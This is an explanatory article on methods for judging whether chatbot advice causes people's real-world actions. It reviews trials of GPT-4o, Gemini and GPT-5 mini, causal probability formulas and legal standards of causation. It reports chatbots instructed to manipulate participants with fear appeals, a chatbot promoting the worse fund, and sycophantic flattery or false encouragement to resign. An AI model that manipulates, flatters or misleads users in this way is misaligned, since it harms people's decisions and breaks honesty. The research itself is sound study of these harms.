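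Documents would be better evidence than writing style of whether users did what they say they did. In KFF's survey, 41 per cent of people who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. In the FCA's survey, about a fifth of those who used AI to choose a financial product had uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements. A chat may therefore contain proof of an action, if the researcher is allowed to look at the attachments. Where it doesn't, researchers could ask a sample of consenting users for a resignation letter or a booking reference, much as the interviewers checked for artificial limbs. The share who could produce one would be a minimum estimate of the share of these statements that are true.

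## Randomised experiments on acting upon chatbot advice

People surveyed about whether a chatbot kept them away from the doctor have to guess what they would otherwise have done. In an experiment, researchers instead compare groups of people who were randomly assigned different information. Random assignment gives each group about the same share of people who were going to book a flight or leave a job anyway, so if more people act in one group than in another, the information is the likely reason.

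In a hypothetical experiment, researchers give 500 travellers a false answer about a visa and another 500 the correct one. In the misled group 350 book a flight, and in the other group 300 do. All 350 could truthfully write "I booked the flight", but the false answer raised the booking rate only from 60 to 70 per cent. Researchers couldn't tell from the comparison which of the 350 would not have booked if given the correct answer. They can't ethically run this experiment with real holidays, so they have tried milder versions with harmless advice, small payments or invented products.

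### Three weeks after a conversation

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that asked people what they had done in their own lives. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 British adults through a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned about 2,050 of them to talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and the other 250 or so to talk to it about hobbies.

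Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a personal problem reported that they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of those who had discussed a hobby. In the paper's breakdown by subject, the figures are 73.0 per cent for health, 70.5 for relationships and 64.8 for careers. All three are below 75.6, so they can't average out to it. The researchers must have counted somewhat different sets of people, and the headline figure is best treated as approximate.

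Both groups received advice from the chatbot, so the gap of 16 percentage points means that people follow advice about personal problems more often than advice about hobbies. It doesn't show what they would have done without the chatbot. Someone who wanted to get fitter, and heard from GPT-4o that a daily walk would help, might have started walking that week anyway. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask a group with the same problems and no advice whether they had started walking too.

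Luettgau and colleagues included the hobby group to test whether discussing a problem with a chatbot improves well-being more than any friendly conversation does. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. In both groups, those who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

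In each group, roughly 6 to 8 per cent of participants got clearly worse on short questionnaires about depression or anxiety. The rates were similar whether people had discussed a painful problem or a hobby, so most of the deterioration would probably have happened over those few weeks anyway. Many of these participants could still have sincerely blamed the chatbot if they had written to a support group. The hobby group had only about 250 people, so the trial could have missed a small difference between the groups.

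Nobody checked whether the participants had done what they reported. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people may misremember or give the answer they think the researchers expect. Careless or obliging answers would raise the figure in both groups, so they would affect the 75.6 per cent more than the difference between the groups.

### High stakes and safe advice

The trial became known for finding that participants reported following more than 60 per cent of advice with high or very high stakes. GPT-4o rated the stakes of the most important piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people don't rely on a chatbot less when more depends on it.

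That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers didn't randomly assign high-stakes advice, so people who received it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The estimate also pointed towards people following advice less at higher stakes, and its 95 per cent interval only just included zero. The researchers left seven people in the highest category off their chart because there were too few to estimate a rate. Following high-stakes advice also needn't mean taking a drastic step. For example, someone advised to plan a career change may follow that advice by updating their CV.

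The advice was also rarely unsafe. Another model screened each reply for harmful advice before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o wrote a replacement for any that was blocked. When the researchers reviewed the blocked replies, they judged that 0.09 per cent of all the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. Without the screening, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message. The screening applied professional standards of safety, and the researchers didn't test whether the chatbot's technical statements were accurate.

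The trial therefore measures how willing people are to act on a chatbot's advice, not how often false claims harm them. People might follow a false claim just as readily, or they might notice that something is wrong. The trial offers only indirect evidence on this. Overall sycophancy had no clear link with following the advice, but a later exploratory analysis found that people followed it more often when the chatbot flattered them. The flattery may not have been the reason, since users influence how a chatbot talks to them.

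### Petitions, funds and food supplements

Experimenters can give participants something to do during the study instead of relying on their reports. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, researchers at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first stated a view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how they would divide money between a steady fund and a risky one.

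Each person then got information from one of three sources, assigned at random. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side and to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear. Others talked to a version with the same secret goal, but with no instruction to manipulate and an instruction not to invent misinformation. The rest flipped over information cards that favoured one side.

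Afterwards, participants stated their view again and had two opportunities to act. The first was to make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The second was to use money from the bonus they expected for taking part to donate to a campaign group, invest in their chosen funds or pay for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, but participants learned this only at the end, so they believed they were spending their own money.

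The researchers report *odds ratios*. The odds of an action are the share of people who take it divided by the share who don't. In the finance experiments, 62.3 per cent of people who had talked to the manipulative chatbot staked some of their bonus, giving odds of 62.3 / 37.7, or 1.65. Among people who had read the cards, 52.1 per cent did so, giving odds of 1.09. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or about 1.52. The share who acted was about a fifth higher in the chatbot group, not 52 per cent higher.

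| Subject | Outcome | After the cards | After the manipulative chatbot | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed sides | 31% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Public policy | Signed a petition | 34% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Public policy | Donated | 12% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance | Changed sides | 35% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Finance | Asked for an adviser | 17% | 20% | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
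| Finance | Staked the bonus | 52% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health | Changed sides | 46% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The chatbot changed beliefs much more than behaviour. In finance, it raised the share of people who changed sides by 30 percentage points, but raised the share who staked their bonus by only 10. In public policy, it clearly increased signatures, which cost nothing, but the increase in donations was small enough to be due to chance. In health, it changed some people's minds but had no clear effect on either action. A researcher who measured only beliefs and assumed that people acted on them would have greatly overestimated the chatbot's effect on behaviour.

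Some of this difference comes from how the researchers counted. Only people who initially disagreed with the chatbot could change sides, but anyone could act, including those who already agreed with it. Participants could also become more convinced of a view they already held. The manipulative chatbot made this much more likely in finance (odds ratio 4.76), somewhat more likely in public policy (1.46) and hardly more likely in health (1.04).

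These actions can be interpreted in more than one way. In finance, the researchers count a payment from anyone who staked money on their final choice of funds, whichever fund the chatbot had promoted, so they would count someone who rejected its advice but became more confident. People may ask to see an adviser because the chatbot persuaded them or because they doubt it. Similarly, a user who says "I told my doctor" may be about to have a false diagnosis corrected.

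The cards used for comparison were also persuasive, so the experiments measure how much more a chatbot achieves than one-sided text does. In health, where the researchers presented the cards as reviews from a focus group, the cards changed more minds than in the other subjects. Participants there also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable. The weak results for health therefore show only that the chatbot did little better than the cards, and it may still have influenced participants.

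Telling the chatbot to manipulate people made surprisingly little difference to what they did. In the public policy experiments, another model detected manipulative techniques in 30.3 per cent of replies from the version with those instructions and 8.8 per cent of replies from the version without them. But 14.7 per cent of people donated after talking to the first version and 14.6 per cent after talking to the second. Searching the transcripts for manipulative language would have revealed little about who was going to donate.

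Like the British trial, these experiments don't measure the effect of false factual claims. The chatbots argued for one side of a question, and participants couldn't look up the funds' past performance because the funds were invented. In the public policy experiments, the researchers forbade participants to leave the browser window, in case they discovered that the campaign groups didn't exist. Outside an experiment, a cautious donor could search for a group's name.

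### A choice with a right answer

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), by economists at the University of Bayreuth, came closer to testing a false claim. Participants chose between two funds, one of which was certain to pay less. Luck couldn't make the wrong choice turn out better than the right one, whereas the office worker's bicycle shop could fail through bad luck.

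Each investor first decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. Two providers then offered funds that followed the same invented index. One charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9 per cent of the final value. The other charged 6 units for each purchase and took 3 per cent. For an investor who puts in *x* units each period, the final values are proportional to:

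low purchase charge: (*x* − 2) × 0.91

low final fee: (*x* − 6) × 0.97

The fund with the low purchase charge is better with 45 units (39.1 against 37.8), and the fund with the low final fee is better with 100 units (91.2 against 89.2). The two are equal at about 66.7 units. Index movements multiply both results by the same number, so they can't change which is larger.

Some investors then chose alone, and others could ask for advice. A random draw determined whether the adviser promoted the better or the worse fund. Without advice, 63.7 per cent of investors chose the better fund.

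| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Other participants | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% |

A chatbot that presents the worse fund as the better deal is making a false claim, and this had a large effect on investors' choices even though they most often sent only one message. The same model, GPT-5 mini, could identify the better fund, and did so 99 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally. Outside the laboratory, chatbots more often mislead people by mistake, but an investor reading the recommendation couldn't tell whether it was mistaken or deliberately misleading.

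The comparison between 87.2 and 34.4 per cent is sound because the researchers randomised which fund the chatbot promoted. The comparison with no advice is slightly weaker. Investors and human advisers had to be online together, so the researchers ran the different versions of the study on different days. The groups differed somewhat in their make-up, but adjusting for education, financial literacy and similar characteristics only changed the estimated damage from the chatbot's bad advice from 29.3 to 30.2 percentage points.

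The often-quoted total of 3,700 participants includes 1,400 who played advisers or banks. The other 2,300 were investors, of whom 300 had no advice and 200 talked to professionals. The study is too small to show whether the chatbot misled people more effectively than the professionals did.

*How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), the University of Bayreuth's press release about the study, reports that among people who chose to invest larger sums, more than 87 per cent picked the better fund without advice, but fewer than half did after misleading advice from the chatbot. These people tended to know more about finance, so knowledge alone didn't protect them. Among people who invested smaller sums, only 28.1 per cent chose well without advice, and bad advice from the chatbot reduced this to 15.8 per cent. Any estimate of the share of mistakes the chatbot caused needs to account for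 the fact that most of these smaller investors would have chosen the worse fund anyway.

Another conclusion in the press release is that disclosing a conflict of interest offered little protection. Investors who used the bank's chatbot learned that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice, but not which fund would earn the bank its bonus. A warning such as "we earn more if you choose this fund" might have worked better.

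The study's greatest weakness as evidence about serious decisions is how little the investors could lose. The payment rules and the average growth of the index imply that choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than nine pence. Participants earned £4.46 on average, including a fixed fee of £2.50. Taking the chatbot's word for it was therefore a reasonable way to save time, although investors would have had to do the arithmetic to know how little was at stake. People might check a recommendation about their pension more carefully.

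### Changes short of action

Other trials measure how people feel about a decision but not what they did. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, analyse the conversations from an earlier trial of career advice for young adults. For four days, participants either discussed their plans with a GPT-4o chatbot or typed answers to nearly the same questions in an online form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, chatbot users ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them. They also scored higher on career flexibility.

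The form is a better comparison than the talk about hobbies was, because both groups thought about the same questions. But the differences were small, with standardised effects of 0.04 to 0.07 on commitment and doubt, where 0 means no difference. The reported results cover attitudes, not whether anyone turned down a job or changed course. Doubt isn't always harmful either, since more doubt about the bicycle shop might have kept the office worker in a job he needed.

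Nepal and colleagues then examined 17,930 messages to find out why the chatbot had this effect. It praised participants in half of its messages, but the praise was not linked to the outcomes. The people it pressed most often for a decision ended the study with the most doubt. The pressure may not have caused that doubt, because the chatbot asked again when participants hesitated, and people who hesitate may end up doubtful whatever a chatbot asks them. Random assignment makes the comparison between the chatbot and the form fair, but not comparisons among the chatbot's own users. Nepal and colleagues accept this and present the pressure as only the most likely explanation.

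In September 2026, some of the Google DeepMind researchers who had studied manipulation published a trial of chatbots that adapt to what they know about a user. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One version remembered the earlier conversations, another had a summary of a questionnaire the user had filled in, and a third had no personal information. The reported outcomes cover people's attitudes and their behaviour within the study, but not whether anyone apologised to a friend or left a partner.

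The researchers observed one kind of behaviour directly. After the last conversation, participants proposed new uses for a household object while a chatbot offered suggestions, some of them impossible. Participants believed that their bonus depended partly on proposing plausible uses. Those who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. Accepting a useless idea for a household object is very different from ending a relationship, but the researchers could count it without relying on anyone's memory.

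After the first conversation, users of both personalised versions rated themselves less likely to take the chatbot's advice than users of the ordinary version did. These ratings rose over the five days in every group. In the British trial, by contrast, giving GPT-4o personal details raised the share of participants who reported following its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The results are hard to compare because the ratings, given straight after a chat, measure an attitude, while the British participants reported what they had done since.

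### From intending to doing

Research on false information faced the gap between intentions and actions before chatbots were common. In 2021 the psychologists Ciara Greene and Gillian Murphy published an experiment in which 3,746 people read invented news stories about COVID-19. People who read that a contact-tracing app had problems reported being 5 per cent less willing to download it. Other stories had no measurable effect on what people intended to do. The app wasn't yet available, so the experiment couldn't show whether the story stopped anyone from downloading it.

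A change in intention usually produces a smaller change in behaviour, because some people who intend to act don't, and some who don't intend to act do so anyway. If *a* is the share of intenders who act and *b* is the share of everyone else who acts, then:

change in action = change in intention × (*a* − *b*)

Suppose a false story reduces the share of people who intend to install an app from 40 to 35 per cent. If half of those who intend to install it do so, and a tenth of the others also install it, installations fall by 5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 2 percentage points, from 26 to 24 per cent. This assumes the story doesn't affect how often people carry out their intentions.

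Smaller effects require much larger experiments. As a rule of thumb, the number of people that each group needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference *d* is:

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average share of people who act. Detecting the change in intention would take about 1,500 people in each group, and detecting the change in installations would take about 7,500. By the same rule, Google DeepMind's researchers would have needed about 2,700 people in each group to reliably detect a true difference in donations of 2.6 percentage points, the difference they observed. They had about 1,200, so their unclear result is only weak evidence that the chatbot had no effect on donations.

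Intentions still help predict what people later report doing. Straight after the conversation, participants in the British trial rated how strongly they intended to follow the advice. Each extra point on this scale was associated with roughly double the odds that they would later report having followed it, making intention the best predictor among the ratings. Part of this link may arise because people who remember saying they would follow the advice are reluctant to admit that they didn't.

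The wording of an intention may also help predict whether a user acts on it. Nepal and colleagues cite counselling research in which clients who stated a commitment more firmly were more likely to act on it later. By that reasoning, a user who writes "I'm handing in my notice on Friday" is more likely to resign than one who writes "maybe I should quit". Excluding all planned actions from a count avoids many false positives, but it also misses people who carried out a firm plan and never returned to the chat.

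### Actions that nobody may test

The best evidence about resignations would come from telling a random half of a group of office workers that their business ideas were certain to succeed, then counting how many in each half left their jobs. No ethics committee should approve that experiment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* states that causing real harm to participants isn't defensible. The study therefore used low stakes, explained the deception to participants at the end, and tested whether they had understood. Luettgau and colleagues similarly chose not to vary the seriousness of participants' problems or of the advice, and filtered out the kind of reply whose effects would be most worrying.

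As a result, the more serious an action is, the less researchers can learn about it directly from an experiment. They have to infer how people would behave with a salary at stake from what they do with a small bonus at stake, and they could overestimate or underestimate how often people would act on a chatbot's advice.

Experiments with small stakes could exaggerate a chatbot's influence. A person about to resign has good reason to be more careful than an investor who stands to lose nine pence. They can sleep on the decision, talk to a partner and look for a second opinion, but many experiments give participants no time for this. Participants may also trust a chatbot more because researchers provided it, and may assume that nothing in a study can do them much harm.

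But laboratory conversations are also short. The British participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and had instructions to treat its advice with caution. Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT about his supposed mathematical discovery lasted 300 hours. A belief that a chatbot supports for weeks may affect a large decision in a way that no single conversation would. In the five-day trial of personalised chatbots, people became more willing to take advice as the days passed, so brief experiments may miss part of the effect.

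Researchers could study more serious decisions by randomly assigning a safeguard instead of false information. A company could add a link to the official rules to a randomly chosen half of its chatbot's answers about visas. Nobody would receive a worse answer than usual. If fewer people in the group with links missed their flights, the difference would show how many missed flights the link had prevented. The same method could test a version of the chatbot that praises business plans less often.

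Such a trial would have to be enormous to measure an effect on rare actions. Suppose that one conversation in 5,000 about a business plan leads to a resignation, and that more cautious answers would halve that rate. The company would need about 240,000 conversations in each group, by the rule of thumb above. A popular chatbot may have that many, but the company would still have to find out who had resigned. If it counted only users who came back and wrote "I quit my job", a more cautious chatbot might appear to prevent resignations because users were less inclined to tell it about them.

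## Tracing a decision to one conversation

In the invented visa experiment, 350 of the 500 misled travellers booked a flight, and about 300 would have booked after a correct answer. If a researcher picks one of the 350 at random, the chance that the false answer caused that person's booking is 50 in 350, or about 14 per cent.

This figure is the *probability of necessity*: the probability that an action which followed an exposure would not have happened without it. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, defined it in 1999. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out when researchers can calculate it from data. Its simplest form is:

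probability of necessity = 1 − 1/RR

The *relative risk* (RR) is the share of exposed people who act divided by the share of unexposed people who act. In the visa experiment, it is 70/60, or about 1.17.

### A million people thinking of resigning

Suppose 1,000,000 people discuss resigning with a chatbot, and 2 per cent of them, or 20,000, would quit within a month anyway. The chatbot assures all 1,000,000, without any basis, that they will soon find a better job, and 2.5 per cent, or 25,000, quit. Of these, 5,000 quit because of the false encouragement. The relative risk is 1.25, so the probability of necessity for any one of the 25,000 is 20 per cent.

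All 25,000 people can truthfully write that they quit their jobs after the chat. Many of the 20,000 who would have quit anyway might also sincerely thank the chatbot, or blame it later.

Encouragement that accounts for a fifth of the resignations can still have very little effect on most people who read it. Tian and Pearl also define a *probability of sufficiency*, which here is the chance that the encouragement leads someone to quit who would otherwise have stayed. That chance is 5,000 out of 980,000, or about 0.5 per cent.

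The assumed 2 per cent is close to the quit rate for American workers in general, which fell to 2.1 per cent in October (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). In hotels and restaurants, the rate was 3.5 per cent in August (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Quits rate 3.5 percent in accommodation and food services, August 2026*).

But many people who ask a chatbot about resigning are unhappy or already have another offer, so the share about to leave may be far higher than the 2 per cent for average workers. The result then depends on whether encouragement adds a fixed number of resignations or increases them in proportion to that share.

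| Would quit anyway | Quit after false encouragement | Relative risk | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 1.25 | 20% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 1.05 | 5% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 1.25 | 20% |
| 2% | 4% | 2 | 50% |
| 2% | 6% | 3 | 67% |

To tell which row is right, a researcher needs to know how often similar people quit after asking the same question and getting a more careful answer. The national quits rate doesn't measure this.

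### When encouragement keeps people in their jobs

The formula is exact only under two assumptions. One is *no confounding*, meaning that the people who received the false claim would otherwise have acted as often as the people who didn't receive it. The other is *no prevention*, meaning that the claim never stops anyone who would otherwise have acted.

The no-prevention assumption could be wrong, because false encouragement may also delay resignations. The office worker who reads that his bicycle shop is certain to succeed may stay in his job for a few more months to save up for bigger premises. Suppose that the encouragement kept 3,000 people like him at work and led 8,000 others to leave. There would still be 25,000 resignations, 5,000 more than without the chatbot, but 8,000 of them, or 32 per cent, would have happened because of it.

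If the claim can prevent some resignations, Tian and Pearl's formula gives only a minimum, here 20 per cent. The maximum is 100 per cent, because the totals would be the same even in the implausible case that the chatbot dissuaded all 20,000 people who would otherwise have quit and persuaded 25,000 others to quit.

Many actions also vary by degree. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the method to outcomes with ordered grades, which could cover a worker who stays, goes part-time or resigns. It also gives minimum and maximum values for cases where the assumptions fail.

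### More likely than not

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than false. If there is no confounding and an exposure doubles the number of people who act, at least half of them acted because of it, so a relative risk above 2 means a probability of necessity above 50 per cent. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, quotes the 1994 edition of a reference manual for American judges, which gave 2.0 as the threshold for deciding that a substance probably caused an individual's disease. Tian and Pearl consider this test conservative because the probability can also be above 50 per cent when the relative risk is lower.

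With only group figures, none of the 25,000 people who quit could meet the test, although 5,000 of them quit because of the chatbot. If the relative risk were 2.1, all of them could meet it, including the 48 per cent who would have quit anyway. In *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) describe criticism of this all-or-nothing approach. They name the American judge Richard Posner as a leading advocate of damages in proportion to the probability of causation, which would give each of the 25,000 a fifth of their loss. When they wrote, courts had not adopted such a rule for toxic substances. Their chapter appeared in the third edition of the Federal Judicial Center's manual for judges, *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which reached its fourth edition in 2025.

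Lawyers separate *general causation*, whether an exposure can cause an injury in anyone, from *specific causation*, whether it caused a particular person's injury. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues explain in *Differential Etiology* that someone who sues over a toxic substance has to prove both. Green and colleagues warn that using group studies to decide an individual's case is "beyond the limits of epidemiology", although courts have long done it.

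One reason for the warning is that the 20 per cent is an average and may not apply to anyone. Suppose the encouragement affects only 100,000 of the million users, perhaps those who were wavering, and raises their resignations from 2,000 to 7,000. The overall figures are the same as before, but the probability of necessity is now 5,000 out of 7,000, or 71 per cent, for a person in this group who quits, and zero for the 18,000 other people who quit.

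Evidence about the individual can therefore change the estimate considerably. Green and colleagues give the example of a disease in which genes account for half of the ordinary cases. If a patient doesn't have those genes, a relative risk just above 1.5 might be enough to conclude that the exposure probably caused the illness.

The same reasoning works for resignations. Suppose 10,000 of the 20,000 people who would have quit anyway had another job offer, and none of the 5,000 whom the chatbot persuaded had one. A man who quit without an offer is one of 15,000, so the probability that the chatbot caused his resignation rises from 20 to 33 per cent. If illness and moves abroad explain another 5,000 resignations, and he was healthy and did not move abroad, it rises to 50 per cent. But Green and colleagues point out that the method is valid only when investigators know a substantial proportion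 of the competing causes. That may be hard with resignations, because people also quit out of boredom or after an argument they never mention to anyone.

Sometimes a false claim only brings an action forward. If the office worker would have resigned in June but resigns in March because of the chatbot, he loses three months' pay. A researcher who counts resignations over the whole year will find no difference, because the worker would have left that year anyway. Green and colleagues similarly point out that when an exposure speeds up an illness, the relative risk understates the probability that the exposure played a part. They add that someone who only hastens a harm owes less than someone who causes all of it.

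### Why a visa error is easier to trace

The probability of necessity is about 14 per cent for the invented traveller's booking, but it could be much higher for her failure to apply for a visa. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 misled travellers arrive at the airport without a visa. Among travellers who received the correct answer, 20 of every 1,000 arrive without one because they forgot to apply or applied too late. The relative risk is then 45, and the probability of necessity is 98 per cent.

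The difference comes from how much else affects the decision. Hardly anyone would knowingly travel without a compulsory visa, so a false answer about whether one is needed is usually decisive. A resignation depends on money, health, family and the manager, and a chatbot's encouragement changes none of these. By the same formula, misleading advice explains about 45 per cent of the wrong choices in the University of Bayreuth's experiment with two funds, where investors had to do a calculation and consider little else.

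An investigator should therefore ask what caused the missing visa rather than the booking. Similarly, the tribunal in *Moffatt* compensated the passenger only for the missed discount, not for the whole journey.

### People who have already decided

People who have made a decision often look for someone to approve of it. Suppose the office worker writes his resignation letter on Monday, asks the chatbot about his bicycle shop on Tuesday, and hands in the letter on Friday. The transcript shows encouragement followed by "I quit my job", but he had already decided to quit, and that was why he started the conversation.

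Sharma and colleagues found that in conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, users most commonly sought validation and built on the chatbot's answers. They rarely tested an idea against reality. Users who wanted moral verdicts almost always asked for them directly, with questions such as "am I wrong". People who ask for approval may still be undecided, but a chatbot that tends to agree will give the most encouragement to the users who sound most eager, and these users were probably the most likely to act without it.

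This kind of confounding can make the simple formula's result badly wrong. Suppose that half of the million users sound eager to resign. They receive false encouragement, and 2.5 per cent of them quit. The other half ask neutrally and receive a balanced answer, and 1 per cent of them quit. The relative risk appears to be 2.5, which gives a probability of necessity of 60 per cent. But if 2 per cent of the eager users would have quit even after a balanced answer, the true probability is 20 per cent.

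Tian and Pearl show how to correct the error by combining ordinary records with an experiment:

probability of necessity = (*A* − *B*) / *C*

Here *A* is the share of all users who quit, *B* is the share who would quit if nobody received false encouragement, and *C* is the share who both received it and quit. In the example, 12,500 eager users and 5,000 others quit, so *A* is 1.75 per cent and *C* is 1.25 per cent. To find *B*, the company gives a random sample of all users a balanced answer, and 1.5 per cent of them quit. The result is (1.75 − 1.5) / 1.25, or 20 per cent. If encouragement can also keep some people at work, 20 per cent is a minimum.

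The experiment only withholds false encouragement and doesn't mislead anyone, so an ethics committee would have much less reason to object. But because *A* and *B* are so close together, the company would need about 41,000 users in each group, by the rule of thumb for sample size, and it would have to find out which of them had quit.

The correction can also raise the figure. In an example that Tian and Pearl admit is contrived, two of 1,000 patients who choose to take a drug die, compared with 28 of 1,000 who choose not to. In a separate randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it. The trial alone suggests a probability of necessity of only 12.5 per cent.

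But at 14 deaths per 1,000, 28 of the 2,000 patients outside the trial would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 deaths among those who avoided it already account for that number, so none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it, and the drug caused both deaths among them. Similarly, if the people most determined to resign talk to their friends instead of a chatbot, a trial on all workers could understate the chatbot's effect on the people who consult it.

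In a single case, the best evidence that the user decided before the conversation is something that predates it, such as a draft letter, a job application or a text to a partner. The opening message can also help, since "Help me write my resignation letter" suggests a firmer decision than "should I resign?" Even then, the chatbot's encouragement may have mattered, because people sometimes lose their nerve. A user who blames the chatbot, as Sharma and colleagues' instructions for action distortion require, may be right that it mattered, but is still guessing what would have happened without it.

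### Two sources with the same mistake

Suppose the traveller asks two chatbots about the visa and both tell her that she doesn't need one. If either had given no answer, the other would still have misled her. Neither answer was necessary for her to miss her holiday, so the probability of necessity is zero for each, even though she missed it because of what the chatbots told her.

The result changes if the false answer is compared with a correct answer instead of no answer. If either chatbot had told her that she needed a visa, the disagreement between them would probably have led her to the embassy's website. On that comparison, each false answer was necessary. Investigators who report a probability of necessity should state what they assume the chatbot would have done instead.

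Green and colleagues describe a cause as a necessary link in a chain of events that leads to the effect, and accept that other chains could have led to the same effect. By this definition, the answer the traveller acted on can be a cause even though another source would have misled her later. Tian and Pearl themselves consider the probability of necessity too crude for cases with several stages, where the steps between cause and effect also matter. The same difficulty arises when a chatbot praises an invention every day for a month, because perhaps no single day's praise was necessary.

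### Gaps in the record

To make any of these judgements, an investigator needs to know what the person read and did, and in which order. A single transcript often lacks this information because people may mention an action only in a later conversation. Sharma and colleagues, who examined each conversation separately, call this limitation "consequential", particularly for judging whether users act on a chatbot's advice.

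Some chatbots also carry information from one conversation to the next. If a chatbot has stored a note that the office worker's business plan is excellent, it may treat this as settled in a later chat, and someone who reads only that chat won't see where the idea came from. Users can also carry information over themselves. Sharma and colleagues found that some people who were strongly attached to their chatbot kept "memory files" and other records to preserve its identity between sessions.

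The company's logs don't record other influences on a user's decision. A user may ask another company's chatbot, read an AI-written summary in a search engine, or talk to a friend. Allan Brooks, for example, also got input from his best friend and from Gemini.

Records also disappear, because users delete conversations and companies keep them for a limited time. Sharma and colleagues used rated conversations to study changes over a year because Anthropic keeps those longer than ordinary ones. Deletion is a particular problem when the loss comes long after the conversation, as when the bicycle shop closes after a year. Keeping every conversation for years would solve this, but it would greatly reduce the privacy of millions of people who have lost nothing.

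### Asking users for the missing pieces

Researchers could ask volunteers to donate their logs from every chatbot they use, along with documents such as receipts and resignation letters. They could use the documents to confirm the actions and their dates, and the logs to check whether another chatbot had made the same false claim.

Donors would give up a lot of privacy. About 2 per cent of the conversations in Sharma and colleagues' sample showed moderate or severe signs of vulnerability, such as abuse, suicidal thoughts or financial collapse. A year of donated chats is likely to include material unrelated to the decision, and may describe a spouse or colleague who never agreed to take part. Removing names from the log offers little protection if the researcher also holds a receipt with the donor's name and address.

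Researchers could limit the damage by collecting less data. A program on the donor's own computer could select only the conversations about the decision, and the donor could black out everything on the receipt except the date and the type of purchase. But the program may miss a relevant conversation, such as one in which the donor had already mentioned wanting to leave. As with other donated logs, researchers could not tell from these cases how often false claims lead to actions.

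Follow-up questions would reach more people. When a user first mentions resigning, a chatbot could ask how likely they are to do so within the next month. Three months later, the company could ask whether they resigned, when they first told somebody, and who else had advised them. The early question matters most because it records the user's intention before the chatbot could change it. The company would also need to ask people who received more careful answers the same questions, for comparison.

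To ask users about a conversation later, the company must keep a record of who discussed what, for months longer than it otherwise might. The question can be dangerous if it appears on a shared screen, for instance when a woman has asked about leaving a violent husband. A neutral invitation, with the subject visible only after she logs in, would reduce that risk. Asking about a resignation may also make some people reconsider it. People who have stopped using the chatbot may never see the question.

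### Comparisons around an update or an outage

Researchers can avoid questioning individuals if something outside their control suddenly gives similar people different information, which economists call a *natural experiment*. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) studies one in American television at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

They compared two consecutive Fox News programmes, *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight*. Before 2020 the two were unusually similar in their subjects and coverage. Carlson began to warn about the virus in January, while Hannity largely ignored or played down the threat until early March. Because the programmes had been so similar, differences between their viewers were less likely to come from different politics or interests.

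Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 1,045 Fox News viewers aged 55 or over about when they started to wash their hands more, cancel trips or avoid large events. After adjusting for age and similar differences, viewers of *Hannity* changed their behaviour four days later than other Fox News viewers, and viewers of *Tucker Carlson Tonight* three days earlier. People may misremember the actions they report, but counties where *Hannity* was relatively more popular also had more recorded COVID-19 cases from early March and more deaths from mid-March.

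People in those counties might still have differed in other ways, so the researchers looked for a reason to watch *Hannity* that was unrelated to its message. Some people turn on the television at a certain hour and watch whatever is on, so *Hannity* draws more viewers where many televisions are on when it starts and Fox News is popular. Bursztyn and colleagues used the combination of these two factors to predict each programme's audience in each county, and again found more cases and deaths where *Hannity* had the larger predicted audience.

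The timing also fits. The programmes' coverage began to converge in late February, the difference in cases levelled off and started to shrink in mid-March, and the difference in deaths did the same two weeks later. A permanent difference between the counties would not explain that sequence.

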